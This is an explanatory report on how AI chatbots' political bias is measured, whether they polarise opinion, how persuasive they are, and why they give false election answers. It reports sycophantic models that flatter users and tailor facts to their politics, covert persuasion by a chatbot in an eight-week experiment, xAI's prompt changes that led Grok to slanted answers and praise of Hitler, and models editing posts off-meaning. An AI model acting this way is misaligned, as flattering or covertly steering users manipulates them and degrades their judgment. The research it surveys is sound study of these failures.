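OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 being very biased. It checked whether they expressed personal political opinions, covered only one side, refused without justification, dismissed the user's view, or amplified the user's political language.

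OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in its older models. Two of the older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. Models showed little bias when answering neutral questions and moderate bias when answering charged ones, especially liberal charged questions. The test left out web search, which seems to have strongly affected Grok's voting advice.

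A month later Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for essays, stories, jokes and other responses on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. On this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four scores as roughly equal. It tested Claude with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the comparison may have favoured Claude.

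Both companies used a language model as the grader because paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. But a grader with the same slant as the model it grades may fail to detect it. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 regrade some answers. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

That agreement is reassuring but does not prove that either grader was right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one only called the issue complex and never did the task. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on what counts as equal treatment.

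### Newer and independent results

Anthropic's newer models score higher on its own test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. With scores this close to 100%, the test can show little further progress.

A stricter independent test gave much lower scores. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, compared how models treated 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's public set of requests but only 38% on their measure of balanced rhetoric. So a model can help both sides and still describe them in unequal terms. The measure averages a three-point score for each pair, so the 38% does not mean that 62% of the model's answers were biased.

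Swedish researchers reached a milder conclusion. They had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 issues and compared their positions with those of the parties in Sweden's 2026 election. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), no single party benefited, and the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. These results are compatible with the leftward lean that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found, because Sweden's political centre is not the same as the midpoint of a list of debating arguments.

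### Asking users and testing real accounts

Developers can also ask people from different parties to rate the same answers. In research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers that more users trusted. Ratings show what bothers users, but users may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. When supporters of both parties rate an answer as fair, that is better evidence of balance than a high average rating from one side.

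Tests of a model through its developer interface miss the effect of what a chatbot remembers about its user. In the last days before the midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts about candidates, the administration and election news, with memory on and off. Two AI judges rated the answers on a seven-point scale. In the preliminary results, given in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory shifted the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation on average.

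ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised. In one extreme case, a Democrat in Michigan got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote Democratic with memory on. A developer that tests only new accounts with no stored memories would miss this difference.

From a sample of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. At a billion answers a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 biased answers daily. The rate is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. Developers should therefore also report the rate among political answers.

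### When the evidence favours one side

Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a tester asks for one essay arguing that voters often impersonate other people at American polling stations and another arguing that they rarely do, which the evidence strongly supports. A model that represents the evidence accurately can cite many studies in the second essay but few in the first, so a grader that expects equally strong evidence in both will mark it down. To get full marks, the model would have to invent evidence for the first essay or withhold it from the second.

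The same problem arises when the evidence is against a claim more common on the left, such as that nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal. Testers can reduce the problem by scoring accuracy separately and using pairs of prompts that mainly concern values or policy. Voter identification is a suitable subject, because someone can accept that impersonation is rare and still think the requirement worthwhile. If a user asks for an essay supporting a weak factual claim, the model can present the best case without making anything up, and should warn that the evidence is weak whichever party the claim helps.

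This conflict also makes a measured political lean hard to interpret. If training for truthfulness moves a model to the left, the training data may be slanted, or the questions may include more false claims that are popular on the right. A test that measures only the lean cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Correcting slant with prompts and training

Adding an instruction to be even-handed is quick, but it can make the model less useful. When Phan and colleagues tried the instruction Anthropic publishes for Claude, rhetoric became more balanced, but answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

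The researchers got better results by training a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 prompts. A grader compared its answers with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example and gave the highest reward to answers midway between the two. The researchers multiplied this balance score by a helpfulness score so that a useless answer earned nothing, however balanced it was. For other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

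The balance score rose from 21% to 62% and the helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the training rewarded much the same qualities as the test. The model's rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's requests, which the researchers had not written, is stronger evidence that the training worked. But the method defines balance using examples written by another language model. If the right-leaning example is extreme and the left-leaning one mild, the midpoint will be too far to the right.

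### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

Developers can also use instructions to introduce slant. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok's replies on unrelated subjects began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, an idea Musk had promoted. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts.

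In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted the instruction and apologised, but blamed other instructions for making Grok imitate the tone of posts it replied to. The same month, Grok told a user that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

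Only the last episode clearly shows the owner correcting an answer he disliked, since xAI blamed staff for the earlier two and may not have intended the praise of Hitler. All of the episodes show that a few lines of text can change answers for every user at once. Before a change to the prompt takes effect, a developer can require a second person to approve it and can run paired tests. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders check it, though they must trust that the published version is complete.

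Later tests show no steady trend. The Swedish researchers linked Grok's positions to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. But in the test by Phan and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average score of the leading models, while the later Grok 4.3 had the lowest. A buyer should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

### The American rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to factual questions and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

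In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as the usage policy and a description of the model and its limits, and provide a way for users to report bad answers. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Critics object that the order imposes the government's own view. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, and counts ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of it, but names no comparable dogma on the right. How far discrimination is systemic is partly a factual question, so a vendor that wants government contracts has a reason to avoid one possible answer.

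In the order's defence, a government may choose what it buys, like other customers, and the order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. A civil servant drafting a letter has good reason to want a model without hidden political instructions. But developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on federal contracts can also affect the answers ordinary users get. The documentation requirements are easier to justify than the definition of neutrality, because they help buyers detect slant of any kind.

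### Whether a model can be neutral

The objection that whoever defines neutrality takes a side implies that no model can be fully neutral. Every answer must put some argument first, use somebody's vocabulary and treat some questions as settled. Calling a question open helps the side with weaker evidence, but calling it settled too early shuts out people who may be right. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

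The argument is sound, but some models are still more slanted than others. By almost any definition, a model that writes a persuasive essay for only one party is less neutral than one that writes equally good essays for both. Developers can therefore reduce slant without first agreeing on what perfect neutrality is.

Researchers have proposed several ways to approximate it. A model can take the midpoint between two camps, but Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint may not be what most people could agree on. They suggest using the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before recommending a policy. They mention a cheaper version in which language models play the citizens, but this could reproduce the slant it is meant to remove.

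A model can also present the full range of reasonable views, though someone must decide which views are reasonable, and short answers have no room for all of them. OpenAI aims to be objective by default and leave the user in control, which respects people's choices but may give them only arguments they already like. Kuenzler and Schmid put more weight on competition, so that no single company's idea of balance reaches everyone. Any developer can publish a list of the questions it treats as settled and those it treats as contested, so that people can challenge particular entries.

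## Preventing AI systems from polarising opinion

Political slant moves users in one direction, but AI could also drive them apart. Suppose two neighbours disagree about rent control. AI could flatter each of them by agreeing. It could also tailor its facts and sources to their politics, rewrite the posts they publish, or rank the posts they see.

To detect whether an AI system polarises opinion, researchers have to measure the distance or hostility between users with opposing views, and compare it with the same measure for similar people who did not use the system. Many well-known experiments measure only whether AI can change someone's mind, but a person who changes their mind may move closer to the other side.

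### Flattery

Language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. After one conversation with a sycophantic model about a real quarrel, participants were less willing to make peace. The study looked at personal quarrels rather than political disagreements.

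In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths explain why flattery could make people overconfident. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 50% chance that he is right, and a chatbot gives him three supporting arguments. He treats each one as twice as likely to turn up if he is right as if he is wrong, so his confidence rises to 89%. But the chatbot picked the arguments because they agree with him, and it would have found three for Maria, who disagrees. Tom becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

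In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues tested how flattering chatbots affected the political opinions of 3,285 participants. The topics included gun control, abortion and immigration, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) summarise the study in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and report that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes.

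Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence that ordinary flattery does not polarise. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then decided alone, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and some consulted one told to flatter more.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but users who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Extra flattery weakened this effect but did not drive people apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts. However, most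 of the decisions had little to do with party loyalty, and people may be worse at discounting flattery about abortion than about investments.

### Training against flattery

A developer can measure flattery by having users with opposite leanings ask a model the same question and counting the arguments it gives for each side. Conlon and Schwardmann used this method to compare their ordinary chatbot with 102 other models from 17 companies. The chatbot was about as flattering as the average model, and newer models were no more flattering than older ones.

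The developer can then train the model to give both users the same main arguments. This could drive users away, since participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones, which they considered highly biased. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to dislike constant contradiction, but they don't seem to want more praise than chatbots already give them.

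Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer could therefore try to correct the one-sided facts and keep the friendly tone. Conlon and Schwardmann varied flattery with instructions, so their experiment does not show how well retraining would work. Simpler remedies look weak, as The Decoder reports that in the study of personal quarrels, neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI protected them.

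### Tailored answers

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok give different facts to people with different politics. It used language models to simulate users who revealed their ideology only through what they said about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots adjusted how much they agreed, how confident they sounded about the same facts, and which news sources they recommended. In 60–90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show whether these differences would polarise people's opinions.

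An analysis quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* found that chatbots steer people away from extreme positions on average, even when they have information about the user's politics. This is compatible with a chatbot agreeing more with a hardliner than with a moderate, because it can do so and still describe the issue in milder terms than the hardliner would.

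Developers can stop a model from using a person's inferred politics when it answers political questions, though the model would still need other details, such as which state the person votes in. Switching off memory would probably help only a little, since memory slightly affected ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton test, and the simulated users in *AI Pandering* also revealed their politics during the conversation. A better rule would let the model vary its examples and tone but require the same facts, sources and level of confidence for everyone. There is no good evidence yet on whether such a rule would reduce polarisation among real users.

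### How persuasive AI can be

Tailored answers matter more if AI is good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

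| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a chatbot could persuade them without being truthful.

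AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, among the participants who answered again, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

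These results show persuasion but not polarisation. The AI argued for a fixed position whatever the participant thought, and 48% of the people who opposed that position ended up supporting it. Each camp could try to polarise people by sending chatbots to its own followers, but making people surer of what they already believe may be harder. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots told to weaken people's views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, while chatbots told to strengthen people's views had no detectable effect. The second result conflicts with what Rathje and colleagues found for flattering chatbots, so the question remains open.

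### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In Hackenburg's experiments, people agreed to discuss a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot slips political arguments into everyday conversations. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who had used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then divided participants at random into three groups:

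1. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
2. A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
3. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert arguments changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 1-point change could be due to chance, but a broader three-question index also showed a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

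The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and did so in only 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Passing mentions did little to persuade the people who saw them. Participants were slightly more likely to call the covert chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

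The chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so any success would have brought supporters and opponents closer together. A company could instead push everybody in one direction, and a shift of even one point could decide a close election. It could also train the model to persuade, which might work better than the instructions Velez and colleagues used.

### Banning covert persuasion

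A developer can forbid its staff and customers from giving a model hidden instructions to promote a political view. The ban would do little harm to honest products, but it has to be enforced. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could repeat the same questions and check whether the answers change. If a chatbot promotes the view in only one in 30 conversations, auditors would need many conversations on suitable subjects to detect it.

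Such a ban would not cover open persuasion, which is far more effective. Banning open persuasion as well would prevent a charity from using AI to make its case or a student from using it to practise a debate. A developer could instead limit the length of persuasive messages. In Hackenburg's experiment, limits on length and speed together reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, but shorter messages also give people less information. Labels seem to help less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

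### A simple model of group opinion

AI can also influence what people say to one another. Suppose opinions about rent control run from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). Half the town is in Maria's camp at 0.5 and half is in Tom's camp at −0.5, so the average is 0. In each round, everyone moves halfway towards the group's average. An AI system with a fixed position of 1 then pulls them slightly towards that position:

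new opinion = 0.95 × (own opinion + group average) / 2 + 0.05 × 1

Averaged over the whole town, this becomes:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05

The average therefore moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the system's position each round. After ten rounds the remaining distance is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the average has reached 0.40. The gap between the camps has shrunk from 1 to less than 0.001, mainly because people listened to each other. The system has changed the town's opinion considerably without polarising it.

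If the system pulls Maria's camp towards 1 and Tom's towards −1, the average stays at 0, but the gap settles at about 0.19 instead of disappearing. If people also stop listening to the other camp and move only towards their own camp's average, the camps reach 0.70 and −0.70 after ten rounds, and the gap grows from 1 to 1.4.

The model assumes that everyone uses the system in every round and gives equal weight to everyone they listen to, and that nobody returns to their original opinion or reacts against the system. The 5% figure is invented. The model shows how small pushes can add up, but it cannot predict how far real people's opinions would move.

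### When AI rewrites posts

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, use a more realistic version, in which people partly hold on to their first opinion and listen only to their contacts:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

The opinion of person i at time t is xᵢ(t), and λᵢ is that person's stubbornness, the weight they give to their first opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the weight they give to contact j, and each person's weights add up to 1. The function f describes how AI changes an opinion before others read it. In the simplest case, f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν, where ν is the position the AI pulls opinions towards and a smaller m means a stronger pull.

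If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the AI's long-run effect on the average is:

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias

The one-off bias is how much the AI would shift the average opinion by editing everybody's first opinion once. In the rent control example, m is 0.95 and the one-off bias is 0.05. The long-run shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are. With no stubbornness, it is 20 times the one-off bias, which takes the average to 1. With a stubbornness of 0.1, it is about six times the one-off bias, or 0.31. With a stubbornness of 0.5, it is slightly smaller than the one-off bias.

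To measure the bias of real models, the researchers had nine of them draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original meaning. Software then scored how strongly each post supported or opposed its topic. Despite the instructions, the models shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. When the researchers put the measured changes into simulations of real social networks, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

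The study found bias in the edited posts but only simulated its effect on opinion, without measuring readers' opinions before and after they read the posts. It also looked only at average opinion, so it shows how AI could shift a population's views overall but not how it could polarise them.

### Checking what AI adds to posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to other people's posts. They used 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. On posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. On anti-abortion posts, most statements supported the author's side and 4% opposed it.

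The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The bias was no longer statistically significant when they removed the one asking for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. The test covered one topic and relied on another language model to classify the statements, but it shows how a developer can trace a bias to a single instruction.

A developer can run the same kind of test before releasing a writing or summarising tool. Telling the model to preserve the author's meaning is not enough, since the biased editing models already had that instruction. The tool can also show users what it changed and let them reject individual edits. Reviewing edits takes time, though, and many users would probably accept everything anyway.

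### What feeds do to opinion and hostility

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right in their views on policy and current events. Hostility between parties, one form of polarisation, did not change detectably.

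Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow afterwards. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss its earlier influence.

An experiment on X provides direct evidence, though only over a short period, that ranking can affect polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 American campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. Participants who saw far fewer of these posts for a week felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while others who saw more of them for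 a week felt 2.5 degrees colder.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The 9,386 participants included a control group with unchanged feeds. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, about as much as the gap grows in two and a half years in the United States. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

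### Ranking by approval across camps

One of the five rankings replaced ordinary political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The estimates suggested that it reduced hostility, but the effect was not statistically significant. The effects were clearer for a ranking that added news from credible sources across the political spectrum, and for one that promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage. Platforms therefore have better evidence for these two than for ranking by cross-party approval alone.

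The commercial cost was small and varied by platform. Across all five rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The cross-party ranking, however, reduced time on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of the added news and a ranking that challenged political stereotypes. Demoting insults and outrage did not detectably worsen their experience.

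Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers and only for participants. They expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists might then write less divisive posts. That is plausible, but writers might also learn to make hostile posts look constructive.

### Using AI to bring people together

Conversations with AI can correct false beliefs that divide people. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If one camp believes the other stole an election, correcting that belief may also reduce hostility, though the trials' average measures only the change in belief.

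AI can also change how people see their political opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the other party's chatbot agreed with participants, the gap between their feelings for the two parties was 5.3 points smaller than when their own party's chatbot agreed, a difference equal to about 11% of the original gap. Participants' positions on the issue did not change.

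Most of the effects had disappeared when measured at least four weeks later, and participants found the surprising conversations less satisfying. The chatbot's character was also invented. If few Republicans hold the view that a friendly Republican chatbot expresses, the chatbot reduces hostility by giving people a false picture of Republicans.

A safer design represents typical political opponents accurately. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some Democrats spent five minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical Republican about environmental policy, while others debated with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared a chatbot that tried to win a debate with one that looked for common ground, and found that this difference changed how the conversation affected attitudes between groups.

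AI can help people who disagree by mediating between them. Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues. Small groups of British participants gave their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. However, deliberation takes more effort than scrolling through a feed, and people who agree to it may be unusually willing to compromise.

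Some people object that reducing polarisation is itself a way of steering opinion. Anger at the other side can be justified, and a movement against a real injustice may need it. Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. But they still relied on language models to classify posts as constructive, and a platform could misuse the same method to bury criticism. It can reduce this risk by publishing its criteria and letting users choose a different ranking. A platform that secretly re-ranked everyone's feed to make users less hostile would also be practising covert persuasion, even if its aim was good.

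## Reducing false answers in conversation

Conversations with AI can both correct and create false beliefs. Suppose Grace has just moved to another county and asks a chatbot for the last day she can register to vote. A wrong date could come from gaps in the model's training, a web page it found or a mistaken assumption in her question, and the right remedy depends on which of these caused the error.

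### Where false answers come from

A model learns well-known facts from thousands of repetitions, but its training text may mention Grace's county office once or never. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model will inevitably produce some false statements if it cannot tell them from facts. Many American registration deadlines fall in early October, so a model may give an early October date for a county it knows nothing about.

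Chatbots also give answers that used to be true. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which Google's AI Mode told a Maryland voter that Congressman Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers 22 of the questions, reports that chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

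Web search can correct outdated facts, but the chatbot may find the wrong page or misread the right one. States United cites a study commissioned by the New York Times in which the sources cited by Google's AI Overviews did not support the answer 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the model.

A chatbot can also read a page correctly and repeat an error in it. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT copied the wrong congressional district from myvotega.com, whose owner told the Post that he was "just a guy with a laptop". ChatGPT used the site even though it labels much of its content as AI-generated.

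Chatbots sometimes draw on pages published to influence voters. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon when asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The Beacon looks like a local newspaper, but all 16 of its stories are about one Democratic candidate. Chatbots can also spread fabricated claims. In October 2026, a fake video with links to Russia accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

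A user's question can contain a false premise. If Grace asks where to vote "now that the state has ended early voting", when it has not, a chatbot that only gives her an address confirms her mistake. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) counted an unchallenged false premise as a failure. Chatbots still failed less often than search engines, although NPR marked a search engine as failing only when the relevant links on the first page contained only false information.

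### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, so answering pays only if:

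p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. With λ = 0, any chance of being right is worth taking. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and would have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others:

| | Always answers | Admits when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with λ = 0 | 70 | 60 |
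| Score with λ = 3 | −20 | 60 |

Developers compete on tests that mostly reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Post-training can further encourage models to guess, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored. They think adding separate tests for false answers would achieve little while the leaderboards still reward guessing.

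The penalty should reflect the harm a wrong answer can do. A wrong deadline could make Grace miss her chance to vote, while a referral to the county takes her only a few minutes to follow up. A developer might set λ at 19 for such questions, so that the model answers only when it is more than 95% confident, and set it much lower for film recommendations.

However, the threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will exceed the 75% threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

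Models' wording is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40.2%). But someone shown a random right answer and a random wrong one, and using hedging to pick the wrong one, would have succeeded only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The same study included questions that lacked necessary context, as Grace's would have if she had not named her state. When models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. A clarifying question, such as "Which state do you live in?", would often be better than guessing or refusing.

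### What abstaining costs

In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, chatbots repeated false claims circulating in the news more often as they stopped declining questions. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), chatbots declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and repeated false claims in 18% of cases. A year later, they declined none and repeated false claims in 35%.

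If every answer that wasn't false was sound, the share of sound answers rose from 51% to 65%. The share of false answers almost doubled, from 18% to 35%. Under the scoring rule above, the average score was 0.51 − 0.18λ in 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35λ in 2025. The older, more cautious chatbots score higher if λ is above about 0.8, so they were better unless a false answer does noticeably less harm than a good answer does good.

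These percentages do not describe everyday use. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that some prompts are deliberately leading and others imitate people trying to spread falsehoods. The most recent figure, from January 2026, is somewhat lower. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of cases, but that audit used only ten claims.

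The Washington Post's test shows the same trade-off. The newspaper asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots left out the congressional district in 48% of the guides and got it wrong in 22% of the rest, so about 41% named the right district. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, mainly because they usually left the district out, but a voter guide is of little use without it.

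Both comparisons show that abstaining has a downside. Because they involve finished products that differ in many ways, they cannot show how much of that downside a developer could avoid by training a model to recognise what it doesn't know.

### The election test before the midterms

The voting errors that McQue reported for NPR in November 2026 came from a study by Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit. Gardner (2026) describes the method in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers took common election searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them word for word into ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

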